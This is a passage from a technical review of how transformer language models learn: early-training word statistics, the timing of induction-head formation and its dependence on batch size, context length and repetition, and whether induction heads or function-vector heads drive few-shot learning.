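The *interchangeability statistic* $\Sigma = B^\top B$ is large for two words that tend to follow the same words. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, it is large for "happy" and "excited", but also for "happy" and "sad". Words with opposite meanings can have a large value because the statistic measures whether two words fit the same place in a sentence.

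The *context statistic* $\Phi$ measures how often word $j$ appears anywhere before word $i$. For texts with $T$ input words it is

$$\Phi_{ij} = \frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\frac1k\sum_{m=1}^{k}P(\text{word } k{+}1 \text{ is } i,\ \text{word } m \text{ is } j) - \mu_j,$$

where $\mu_j$ makes each column sum to zero. In TinyStories, it links "fish" to "pond", "lake" and "boat".

The *attention statistic* $Q$ combines the other two. At each position in the text, $\Sigma\Phi$ gives every word up to that point a score for how well it predicts the word that actually comes next. The difference between each score and the average, divided by the number of words so far, is added to the entry of $Q$ for the current word and the scored word. Averaged over the text, $Q$ shows which context words help the model predict what follows a given word.

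### Three sentences worked through

Suppose the whole training text is:

- the pond has fish
- the nest has birds
- the small fish swim

"Has" comes before "fish" once and before "birds" once, so its bigram entry is $\tfrac19 - \tfrac1{36} = 0.083$ for both. The output matrix alone therefore does not favour either word after "the pond has". The context statistic can help, because "pond" appears before "fish" but never before "birds". Before centring, its entries are 1/27 for "fish" and 0 for "birds".

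When a head attends to "pond", the value and output matrices turn that word into scores for the next word. Apart from factors that depend on the number of steps, $\Phi^\top\Sigma$ gives these scores, here in millionths:

| Attended word | Score for "fish" | Score for "birds" |
|---|---|---|
| pond | 447 | 132 |
| nest | 46 | 189 |

"Pond" favours "fish" and "nest" favours "birds". The other two words, "the" and "has", favour "fish", which is more common in this text. If attention is spread evenly over the three words of the prompt, "fish" therefore stays ahead of "birds" after "the nest has", but by only about half as much as after "the pond has".

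From the third step, the attention changes too. Working out $Q$ shows that "has" starts to attend more to "pond", "nest" and itself, and less to "the".

"Pond" also gives "birds" a positive score, although the two never occur together, because "birds" can follow "has" just as "fish" can. The leading terms spread each association over interchangeable words. If the third sentence were "the barn has cows", then "fish", "birds" and "cows" would be fully interchangeable, and "pond" would give all three the same score. The leading terms can distinguish two words only if the words directly before them differ or occur with different frequencies.

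### How well trained weights match

Im and colleagues trained a three-layer version of their model on TinyStories, with a vocabulary of 3,000 words and 200 words per text. They compared the trained matrices with the leading terms using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices differ only in overall scale. With a step size of 0.005, the similarity stayed above 0.998 for all matrices throughout 100 passes through the data. With a step size of 0.05, it was at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100.

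The match lasts far longer than the theorem guarantees. For this model and the smaller step size, the theorem covers only the first five steps, while the experiment ran for 3,200. The guarantee for the key-query matrices is even weaker. When the weights start at small random values, the theorem requires a step size of at least $1/T$, and its error bound then exceeds the leading term. (If the weights start at exactly zero, smaller steps can make the bound informative.) The evidence for the attention formula is therefore mainly experimental.

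But the model had not learned much by the end. With the larger step size, its loss fell from 8.00 to 5.35, which is like going from guessing among 3,000 equally likely words to guessing among about 210. The high similarity is therefore weak evidence about a model that predicts well.

Im and colleagues also removed the leading term from one matrix at a time. Removing it from the output matrix raised the loss from 5.35 to 8.29, slightly worse than uniform guessing. Removing it from one layer's value matrix gave losses between 6.19 and 6.53, but removing it from one layer's key-query matrix gave at most 5.36. The attention formula may be accurate, but the term it describes hardly affects the predictions at this stage.

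The researchers then tested the theory on Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. They used the version with 1.4 billion weights, which has many heads per layer and includes feed-forward layers. Because its weights are not tables of words, they gave the model one word at a time and compared the similarities between its internal vectors with the theory's predictions. Agreement was very strong at first in all 24 layers, then weakened, starting with the earlier layers. The comparison ends at training step 512.

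The key-query matrices also appeared to match, except in the first layer. This result is harder to interpret because the measurement multiplies these matrices by the word vectors on both sides. A random key-query matrix would largely preserve the similarities between the word vectors, so the match could come from the vectors alone. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) lends some support to this possibility, finding that average attention patterns in Pythia barely change before step 128 and look much like those of random weights.

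### Why the approximation fails later

The leading terms rest on the assumptions that the model still gives all words nearly equal probability and that attention is still nearly even, but both assumptions become false as training continues.

The three-sentence text shows how the first one fails. If one ignores attention, the score of "fish" after "has" grows at a rate of

$$\frac29\left(\frac12 - p\right),$$

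where $p$ is the probability that the model currently gives to "fish". At the start $p = 1/8$ and the rate is 0.083, which is exactly the bigram entry. Once $p$ reaches 0.4, the rate has dropped to 0.022, and at 0.5 it is zero. But the leading term keeps growing at 0.083 per unit of training time.

The entries for common words grow faster and level off sooner than those for rarer words, which then catch up. Because the entries do not all slow down by the same proportion, the pattern changes, and so does the cosine similarity. A single coefficient can then no longer describe the matrix.

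Once attention is uneven, the gradients also depend on which words the model already attends to, and the weights can come to reflect new statistics. *Context Staircase* (2026) reports such a change in a model with 0.7 billion weights trained on 36 billion tokens. The similarities between the model's word embeddings first followed next-word statistics, and additional statistical structure appeared later.

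### Distinctive and common words in Scan and Snap

An earlier paper, *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (2021), also started from even attention. It analysed the first gradient of a translation model under this assumption and connected it to IBM Model 1, a classical method for working out which words are translations of each other.

*Scan and Snap* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) follows attention itself over a longer stretch of training. It studies one attention layer that predicts the next word from a long context and ignores word order. A word is *distinctive* if it appears in the context of only one possible next word, and *common* if it appears with several. When the model predicts what follows "has" in the three-sentence text, "pond" and "nest" are distinctive and "the" is common.

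Attention to distinctive words provably grows during training. If there is only one common word, attention to it shrinks, but with several common words this result needs further conditions. The reason is much the same as for $Q$: attending to "the" does not help the model tell "fish" from "birds".

Distinctive words also compete with one another. If $\rho$ is the ratio of the attention on a frequent distinctive word to that on a rarer one, then with all scores starting at zero,

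$$\rho(t)^2 - 1 = \left(\rho(0)^2 - 1\right)e^{2z(t)},$$

where $z$ is the attention score of the frequent word. A word that occurs twice as often starts with twice the attention. By the time $e^{2z}$ reaches 5, it has four times as much. This gradual elimination of rarer words is the "scan".

The "snap" is a slowdown that keeps the most frequent word from quickly taking all the attention. As the output layer learns to predict the next word, its errors shrink, and so does the gradient that reaches the attention layer. After about $2K\ln M/\eta_{\text{out}}$ steps, where $K$ is the number of possible next words, $M$ is the vocabulary size and $\eta_{\text{out}}$ is the output layer's learning rate, attention changes only logarithmically. With ten possible next words, a vocabulary of 1,000 and a learning rate of 0.5, this happens after about 280 steps. A faster output layer slows the attention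 earlier and leaves it spread over more words. This estimate comes from an approximate derivation that assumes a single common word.

Tian and colleagues tested the theory on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using transformers with one and three layers. First-layer attention concentrated on fewer words and then almost stopped changing, even though the learning rate stayed constant. This fits the theory, but attention could behave this way for other reasons, so the result is weaker evidence that distinctive words come to receive more attention than common ones.

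*Scan and Snap* assumes that the output layer learns much faster than the attention layer. Im and colleagues derive this order for the start of training, using the same learning rate for all weights. Their model also includes word positions and several layers, but their theorem covers a much shorter period of training. *JoMA* (2023), a follow-up to *Scan and Snap*, adds feed-forward layers and residual connections. It predicts that with nonlinear activations, attention first concentrates on the most important words and later spreads back to less important ones.

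### What the weights store and what the prompt supplies

All of these associations are stored in the weights. "Pond" has to be in the prompt to make "fish" more likely, but the link between the two words comes from the training text. If a prompt stated several times that a certain pond has only birds, the leading terms would still connect "pond" with "fish".

These terms also cannot produce an induction head, because its two layers do different jobs, whereas every layer in the theorem has the same leading terms. For example, suppose a task rewards only in-context learning. Its prompts are lists of item-label pairs from a fixed vocabulary, and every word is equally likely to follow every other word across the whole dataset. Then $B$ is zero, and so are the other leading terms, since each contains $B$ as a factor. The prompts contain a rule that a model could learn, but the average word counts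 do not capture it.

Adler and colleagues measured when Pythia begins to use more than such averages. They calculated each head's average attention from one word to another in three models, with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion weights. They then replaced every head's output with a prediction from these averages. The prediction depends on the words in the prompt but not on their order. They made this replacement only at positions with one of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, which make up about 65% of the text.

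Up to about step 100, the replacement changed the loss by only a few thousandths, although the loss had already fallen by more than 3. From about step 128, the replacement began to increase the loss, and the increase grew sharply through steps 1,000 to 2,000, when induction heads form in these models. This growth came at the same point in all three models, though the largest has 75 times as many weights as the smallest. Adler and colleagues take this as a sign that the amount of training data determines the timing. However, the three models had trained on the same number of tokens at each step, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the amount of data from that of the number of steps.

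## When induction heads appear in language model pretraining

The Pythia models all trained with the same batch size (the number of text sequences per weight update) and context length (the number of tokens per sequence), so they cannot show what determines when induction heads appear. Aoyama and colleagues varied both, with batch sizes from 4 to 512 and context lengths from 4 to 2,048. Most of their models had the GPT-2 design with two layers, eight attention heads per layer and 50 million weights, and each trained from scratch on one billion tokens of English web text.

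Earlier estimates of the timing disagree. Aoyama and colleagues cite Olsson and colleagues for a range of one to three billion tokens, whereas *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives 2.5 to 5 billion for the same models. A previous study by Aoyama and Wilcox found a range of 64 million to two billion tokens, depending partly on batch size.

### Detecting an induction head

The usual test is the prefix-matching score. A model reads $n$ random tokens twice in a row, usually with $n = 50$. In the short sequence 7 3 9 7 3 9, an induction head at the second 7 should attend to the first 3, because 3 is what followed 7 before. The score is the average attention that a head puts on the right position throughout the second copy,

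$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{i+1,\;n+i},$$

where $a_{ij}$ is again the attention from position $j$ to position $i$. A perfect head scores 1. Since the tokens are random, associations stored in the weights are of no use.

For each model, Aoyama and colleagues tracked the best head's score during training. The score stays flat, rises steeply and levels off, so they fitted three straight segments to the curve and took the first bend, where the rise starts, as the moment when induction heads appear. The score measures only where a head attends, and the model's accuracy at continuing the repeated sequence improved slightly later.

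### A law for the number of updates

Larger batches and longer contexts both made induction heads appear after fewer updates. For batch size $B$ and context length $C$, the fitted law is

$$\text{updates} = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

The numerator is about 574,000. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, the law gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens.

Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their settings with three random seeds each, which allows a comparison with the law:

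| Batch size | Context length | Updates, measured | Updates, law | Tokens, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 15,600 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 6,600 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,800 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,800 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,300 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 780 | 426 million |

The law matches the overall trend, but its predictions for individual settings are off by up to about a third. With longer contexts and larger batches, induction heads appear after fewer updates but more tokens (last column), because each update uses more text.

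The predicted and measured numbers of tokens have a correlation of 0.986 across 35 models. This overstates the law's accuracy, because both numbers include the product of batch size and context length, which varied by a factor of about 4,000. A stricter test is to fit the law to four fifths of the models and predict the number of updates for the rest. In that test, the law explained between 77% and 93% of the variation, which is still good for a formula with three fitted parameters.

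Induction heads can appear earlier in training even when the final model is worse. With contexts of 1,024 tokens, the final loss on new text improved as the batch size rose to 64 and then got worse, although the heads kept appearing earlier. With a fixed amount of text, larger batches leave fewer updates, about 61,000 for a batch size of 16 but only 1,900 for 512.

### Whether the size of the model matters

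The 35 models range from 50 million to 7 billion weights, a factor of 140. They include GPT-2 models with 125 and 350 million weights and six Pythia models. When Aoyama and colleagues added model size to the law, the fitted exponent for size was −0.003, which is practically zero.

However, the 95% interval for this exponent runs from −0.130 to 0.125. Over the full range of sizes, the low end would mean that the largest model needs about half as many updates as the smallest, and the high end almost twice as many. The data therefore rule out a strong effect of size but not a moderate one. All the models above 350 million weights are also Pythia models with the same batch size and context length. The law predicts that their induction heads appear at about update 390, but the public checkpoints near there are at updates 256, 512 and 1,000, so differences of about a hundred updates would be hard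 to see.

A model's size seems to affect what it can do with its attention. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights, using ten random seeds for each size. They gave each model a prompt with a repeated series of numbers and recorded when during training the right number became its most probable continuation. Larger models reached this point earlier on average. All twenty models with 160 or 410 million weights reached it, but some of the smaller ones never did.

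Both results can be true, because a head can begin to attend to the right place well before the model's prediction changes. But the ability did depend on attention. Baherwani and colleagues recovered most of it by inserting the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint into the one before it. Plausibly, model size has little influence on when the first induction head starts to form and more on how soon a model has enough good heads to copy reliably.

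The law also doesn't account for the kind of text. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed models with about a billion active weights until their induction circuits reached final size. This took 20 to 23 billion tokens on DCLM, a collection of filtered web pages, and about 6 billion on the Pile, a mixture of web text, books, code and other sources. The law predicts when the circuits start to form, which is much earlier, so these figures don't contradict it. They suggest that the data affects how long formation takes, although the models also differed in architecture.

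### How often pairs must repeat, and how reliably

One obvious difference between texts is how much they repeat themselves. An induction head is useful only if pairs of neighbouring tokens, called bigrams, come back later in the same context. Aoyama and colleagues describe this with two numbers:

- *Frequency* is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context.
- *Reliability* is how often such a repeated token has the same successor as before.

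In "the cat saw the dog and the cat ran", three of the nine tokens are repeats ("the" twice and "cat" once), so the frequency is 1/3. Only one of those three, the last "the", is followed by a token that followed it earlier ("cat"), so the reliability is also 1/3.

To vary these numbers separately, the researchers generated artificial text from the bigram statistics of real text and imposed a chosen frequency and reliability on the second half of each 64-token sequence. They trained 60 models, one for each combination. The fitted boundary between success and failure is

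$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

On this line, the formula predicts a score of one half for the best head. The required reliability rises from about 0.20 at a frequency of 0.5 to 0.37 at 0.1 and 0.89 at 0.01.

Reliability matters more than frequency. Induction heads formed when frequency was 0.1 and reliability was 0.9, but not when the two values were swapped, even though both settings produce the same number of repeated bigrams. In the swapped setting, copying the earlier successor would be wrong nine times out of ten. The burstiness theorem in the 2026 paper *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* counts only copies of the relevant pair, so it does not cover these misleading repeats.

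The exact thresholds do not carry over to natural text. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, sequences of 64 tokens have an average frequency of 0.17 and a reliability of 0.07. Models trained on this text at the same context length formed induction heads, even though no artificial dataset with a reliability of 0.1 produced them. The likely reason is that reliability varies widely between words in natural text. In a story, "Potter" may follow "Harry" nearly every time, while a different word follows "the" almost every time. The artificial text used the same rate for every token, so no pairs repeated much more reliably than others.

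Other properties of the data mattered only near the boundary. In a further experiment with fully synthetic languages, a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3 were enough in only one of nine cases. The language in that case shared three properties with real languages: a few words were very common and most were rare, each word influenced the next, and words fell into groups with similar successors.

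### Why very short contexts fail

With contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens, no induction heads formed in natural text. Raw scores are misleading at these lengths, because a head with only four tokens in its context will often attend to the right one by chance. Aoyama and colleagues estimated by simulation that a score would have to exceed 0.72, 0.35 and 0.16, respectively, to be distinguishable from chance, and no model's score did. Lack of training does not explain this, since with a context length of 16 and 16 sequences per batch, a billion tokens allow 3.9 million updates, about a hundred times as many as the law would require.

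Models can learn the mechanism from short sequences. In a replication note published with the paper of Olsson and colleagues, Tom Lieberum reports that models easily learned induction from synthetic data with a context length of 4. Short pieces of natural text, however, contain little repetition. More than 95% of the sequences at these three lengths had no repeated bigram.

Two experiments directly changed the training signal from repeated bigrams. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained models with a billion weights on the Pile. For one model, they removed the loss at every token that completed a repeated bigram, 31.7% of the text, but kept these tokens in the input. This model developed fewer and weaker induction heads, without the usual sudden change. After 5,000 updates, it continued a repeated random sequence correctly 13.3% of the time,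 compared with 93.7% for ordinary training. Removing the loss at the same number of randomly chosen tokens left accuracy at 93.5%, so a general reduction in training signal cannot explain the difference. *Patterning* (2026) reports a similar result, and also found that giving such tokens more weight in the loss made induction heads form sooner and become stronger. These experiments are good causal evidence that repeated bigrams drive the formation of induction heads in text.

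### The toy models predict the opposite effect of length

The three-coefficient model of Muşat and colleagues predicts that the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the number of item-label pairs, so a prompt 16 times as long should take 256 times as many updates. In natural text, increasing the length from 64 to 1,024 tokens instead reduced the number of updates by a factor of about six. The number of training tokens needed rose, but only about 2.5-fold.

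Slow learning in long prompts is not peculiar to that model. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, studied the general problem of learning to attend to a few relevant tokens among many. In their simplest task, a model sees $T$ random vectors of $d$ numbers, and the right answer is a fixed linear function of the last one. Two coefficients describe training. One, $w$, says how far the output weights have learned the function, and the other, $g$, is the attention score of the relevant vector minus that of the others. Both start at zero, and early in training they obey

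$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \lambda(1+g), \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = \lambda w, \qquad \lambda = \frac{b}{\sqrt{d}\,T},$$

where $b$ is the number of copies of the relevant vector in the prompt. As in the induction-head models, the output weights move first, and each coefficient then speeds up the other. The length of the plateau is roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$, so doubling the prompt doubles it and doubling the number of copies halves it. Simulations matched this almost exactly.

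Here the time grows only in proportion to the length because a single attention pattern has to form, whereas an induction head needs two. When Zucchet and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to recall the partner of an item from a list of pairs, the number of updates needed grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25. They suspect that each of the two attention patterns adds about one to the exponent. This fits the model of Muşat and colleagues, where the gradient of the matching coefficient also contains two small factors. It is also evidence that the square law does not depend on the model's idealizations, since these transformers had feed-forward layers and trained with Adam on random batches of 32 prompts. The exact exponents are less certain, because in a one-layer version of the simpler task the exponent for length was 1.07 with plain stochastic gradient descent and 0.57 with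 Adam.

Repetition also sped up learning in the recall task. When the queried pair occurred several times in a prompt, the ability appeared up to four times as fast, even on test prompts without repetition. Querying the same two items more often across the training prompts made it appear up to twice as fast. In the simple task, this second kind of repetition works because the output weights quickly learn the frequent vector. This gives attention an early gradient, which then helps with all the other vectors. But too much repetition led to overfitting. For example, if the queried pair occurs at least twice in a prompt, a model can succeed by answering with the most frequent label, without matching anything.

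### Testing the explanation

A toy prompt contains one relevant pair and one prediction to learn from, however long it is, whereas a longer piece of text contains more of both. Aoyama and colleagues distinguish three effects of a longer context: each update covers more tokens, the text contains more repeated bigrams, and the right token is harder to find among the others. Only the third occurs in the toy tasks. The researchers think the first two dominate in text, which is a reasonable inference, but their experiments don't establish it.

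There is good evidence for the first effect. Larger batches add tokens without changing the length or repetition of the sequences, and they also make induction heads appear after fewer updates, presumably because averaging over more text makes the gradient less noisy. This effect cannot appear in the model of Muşat and colleagues, because it uses the population loss, which has no gradient noise.

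More tokens per update cannot be the whole explanation, though, because then doubling the batch size would help as much as doubling the context length. According to the law, doubling the batch size saves 23% of the updates and doubling the context length saves 35%. Fitting the law only to the six settings with repeated seeds narrows this gap but does not reverse it. Longer contexts seem to help in some other way too, and repetition is the obvious candidate. In the web text, as the context grows from 64 to 1,024 tokens, average frequency rises from 0.17 to 0.46 and reliability from 0.07 to 0.14. Multiplying frequency, reliability and length gives roughly one repeated bigram per sequence at 64 tokens and about 65 at 1,024. Muşat and colleagues conjecture that burstiness shortens the *effective* length of the context. The simple task of Zucchet and colleagues has this property. Only the ratio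 $T/b$ matters, so a prompt that is 16 times as long is no harder if it has 16 times as many relevant copies.

A more direct test gives weaker support for the repetition explanation. Aoyama and colleagues kept batch size and context length fixed and varied only the share of sequences that contained a repeated bigram. More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise faster but had no statistically significant effect on when the rise began. They conclude that repetition affects the speed of the rise and that the number of tokens per update determines its start. That conclusion may be too firm. The correlation between repetition and starting time was −0.64, in the direction the repetition explanation predicts, but there were too few models to distinguish such a correlation from chance. The earlier formation in *Patterning* also suggests that repetition affects the start. The number of tokens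 per update probably explains much of the earlier start in longer contexts, and repetition some of the rest. A cleaner test would lengthen the toy prompts while adding relevant pairs and predictions in proportion.

The right token is still hard to find in text, and this difficulty may eventually dominate. In synthetic experiments, Baherwani and colleagues trained models to predict patterns in which each cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. Longer rows lengthened the plateau even when the number of tokens per update was held constant, and with 512 cells per row the models made no progress in 10,000 updates. When the researchers biased attention towards the right cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 updates at every length.

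In natural text, increasing the context length helped less at the upper end of the range. Doubling it from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens reduced the number of updates before induction heads appeared by only about 10%, while the law predicts 35%. In another set of runs with up to 4,096 tokens, Aoyama and colleagues saw signs that the longest contexts delayed induction heads. They are unsure whether this effect is systematic and suggest that the law may hold only until extra tokens and extra repetition stop helping. Applying the law to models trained on much longer contexts would therefore be risky.

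## Whether induction heads account for few-shot learning in language models

Much of the theory of induction heads rests on an inference from timing. Induction heads form abruptly and in-context learning improves at the same time, so explaining how the heads form should also explain the improvement. Muşat and colleagues, for example, motivate their model by describing induction heads as particularly important for in-context learning. The inference holds only if the heads cause the improvement and "in-context learning" means the same thing in the measurements as in the explanation. Most people use the term to mean few-shot learning.

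### The evidence from 2022

The inference goes back to Olsson and colleagues, who compared the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. The drop between the two, which later papers call the token-loss difference, was below 0.15 before induction heads formed and about 0.4 afterwards. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

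Individual predictions changed as expected if the model was copying earlier text. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the model became much better at completing "the Dursleys", a repeated name. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

The causal evidence for small models came from two experiments. Olsson and colleagues switched off the induction heads in small attention-only models, which removed almost all of the token-loss difference. They also changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the previous token, which lets a single layer act as an induction head. One-layer models normally show little in-context learning by this measure, but they did show it with this change, and deeper models improved earlier in training.

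For large models, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" mostly shows that induction heads form at about the same time as in-context learning improves. This evidence comes from only about 15 checkpoints per model, and the paper reports no experiments that switch off heads in these models. It also notes that the two changes may have a common cause, because a model may be learning at that point to combine its layers more generally, which would make induction heads possible along with other mechanisms.

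Olsson and colleagues found suggestive examples in a model with 13 billion weights. One head attended to the matching words when a sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another, given lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category. Both heads also copied random sequences, so they were induction heads by the usual definition. These examples make it plausible that induction heads can do more than copy, but a few selected heads cannot show how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on induction heads. Olsson and colleagues called their evidence preliminary and indirect.

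Another problem is that the token-loss difference is a poor guide to few-shot learning. Once the induction heads had formed, the difference stayed at about 0.4 for the rest of training, and it was about the same for models of very different sizes. But Brown and colleagues found that few-shot accuracy rises strongly with model size.

### Function-vector heads

Few-shot learning might instead depend on a second kind of attention head, called a function-vector head. The outputs of these heads carry a *function vector*, a compact representation of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as "give the opposite". Adding this vector to a model's residual stream can make the model perform the task without any useful examples.

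Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2. To find function-vector heads, they used a method in three steps:

1. Record a head's average output $\bar a$ over many correct prompts for one task, such as naming capitals.
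2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that Greece might go with Beijing and China with Athens. The examples no longer show the task.
3. Replace the head's output on a shuffled prompt with $\bar a$ and see how much more probable the right answer becomes.

The head's score is therefore

$$P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{shuffled prompt, output set to } \bar a) - P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{shuffled prompt}),$$

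averaged over prompts and tasks. The induction score is the prefix-matching score.

Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly different heads. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% by both scores, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15%. But the scores are related. In most models, a typical function-vector head has a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranks similarly high by function-vector score. An experiment that removes heads with high induction scores can therefore accidentally remove part of the function-vector mechanism.

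### Removing one kind of head at a time

Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of a model's heads by replacing each head's output with its average. They then measured accuracy, with ten examples per prompt, on 19 tasks they had not used to identify the function-vector heads.

At first they chose which heads to remove by score alone. Removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads, which in turn hurt it more than removing random heads. They then repeated the experiment, sparing any induction head in the top 2% by function-vector score and any function-vector head in the top 2% by induction score. In models with more than a billion weights, removing the remaining induction heads hurt about as little as removing random heads, while removing the remaining function-vector heads still caused a large drop. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered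 about equally.

By contrast, the token-loss difference depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads in models above 345 million weights, although the gap narrowed with size. Olsson and colleagues could therefore be right about their own measure while the conclusion about few-shot learning was wrong.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards function-vector heads. Their score measures how much a head helps a model give the right few-shot answer, so these heads are almost certain to matter for few-shot accuracy, even on new tasks. The induction score, by contrast, only measures attention on random tokens. The more informative result is that induction heads without a function-vector role matter little in the larger models.

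Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same split in three newer models based on a 3-billion-weight design. One was an ordinary transformer, one started with four layers and gained more during training by copying existing ones, and one applied a block of layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy more, and removing induction heads hurt the token-loss difference more. But removing many induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more in the other two models than in the ordinary one, even with the strongest function-vector heads left in place. How much few-shot learning depends on induction heads therefore varies with the architecture.

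Function-vector heads may not be a single type either. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selected candidate heads in three Pythia models by how strongly they react to the labels in the examples, and found that some work against the correct answer.

### Tasks that do depend on induction heads

Other experiments found a larger role for induction heads. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova removed a small share of these heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern recognition fell by up to about 32%, to nearly the level of random guessing. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to predict artificial token sequences from context. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to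 chance, and a 3-billion-weight model did only somewhat better than chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

Yin and Steinhardt attribute earlier results such as Crosbie and Shutova's partly to the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads. The kind of task probably matters too, because predicting an artificial sequence means finding an earlier pattern and continuing it, which is what an induction head does.

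Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, identified *concept-level* induction heads, which copy whole words by meaning rather than literally. These heads support word-by-word translation, while models need ordinary induction heads to copy nonsense exactly. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the ordinary heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated word for word. The translating head that Olsson and colleagues found may have been an early example of a concept-level head.

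Adding more copying to the training data does not reliably improve few-shot learning either. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed repeated strings of 20 random tokens into the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion weights. In the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers, but few-shot scores barely changed. At the largest size, the model trained only on natural text did best on simple tasks such as capitalizing a word. Removing the strongest induction heads from the naturally trained models still lowered their scores on these tasks by 15 to 23%. Sabry and Belz did not exclude function-vector heads from the removal, so this drop could come from heads that are both types.

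### Whether one kind of head grows out of the other

Even if induction heads matter little in a finished model, few-shot learning might depend on them to develop during training. Yin and Steinhardt looked for evidence of this in eight checkpoints of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time as the induction heads appeared and kept improving long afterwards.

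Many of the final function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which later fell as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers found no head that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that some heads first learn induction, which is simpler, and then develop the more effective function-vector mechanism from it.

They also consider that these heads may do several jobs at once, and that their induction scores fall because their attention is split among those jobs. They think this explanation fits less well, since function-vector heads with low induction scores matter a lot for few-shot accuracy. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, which the stepping-stone explanation does not account for. Observing the order of events cannot settle the question, for the same reason as in 2022. A better test is to prevent induction heads from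 forming and see whether few-shot learning still develops.

### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues came close to such a test. They trained a billion-parameter model on 41.7 billion tokens of text, leaving out the loss at the 31.7% of tokens that completed a repeated bigram. In the ordinary model, trained without this mask, 12 of the 128 attention heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training. In the masked model, only one head did, and its score rose gradually. At the end of training, the masked model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's.

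To see what this did to few-shot learning, the researchers separated two kinds of task:

- In an *extractive* task, the answer is in the input. For example, the model sees three words and has to return the first.
- In an *abstractive* task, the model has to produce something new. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the answer is "Cairo".

The masked model did worse on nearly all the extractive tasks. It scored 19% at returning the first of three words, compared with 95% for the ordinary model.

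On 34 abstractive tasks, with five examples per prompt, the masked model did almost as well as the ordinary one, with an average accuracy of 19.5% against 20.6%. Some of the tasks have only a few possible answers, however, so the right one may appear in the examples by chance, and a model can then succeed by repeating it. Şahin and colleagues therefore ran a second version of the test, in which no example had the same answer as the query. The masked model then scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%.

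| Type of task | Number of tasks | Ordinary model | Masked model | Ordinary, answer kept out | Masked, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and word length | 8 | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Grammar and word meaning | 4 | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| World knowledge | 11 | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation | 8 | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying passages | 3 | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
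| All | 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

One of the knowledge tasks shows how much copying can inflate a score. The model has to name the instrument a musician plays, and there are only four possible answers. The ordinary model scored 23.9% in the first version and 0.0% when the right answer was not in the examples. It was apparently repeating instruments from the prompt without knowing which musician played which instrument.

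The second version is also biased, because it penalizes copying. In sentiment classification, for example, if the review to be classified is positive, every example in the prompt is negative. A model that picks its answer from the labels in the prompt will fail, even though that strategy is sensible in ordinary few-shot classification. The masked model's lead of 22.1% to 15.1% therefore exaggerates its advantage.

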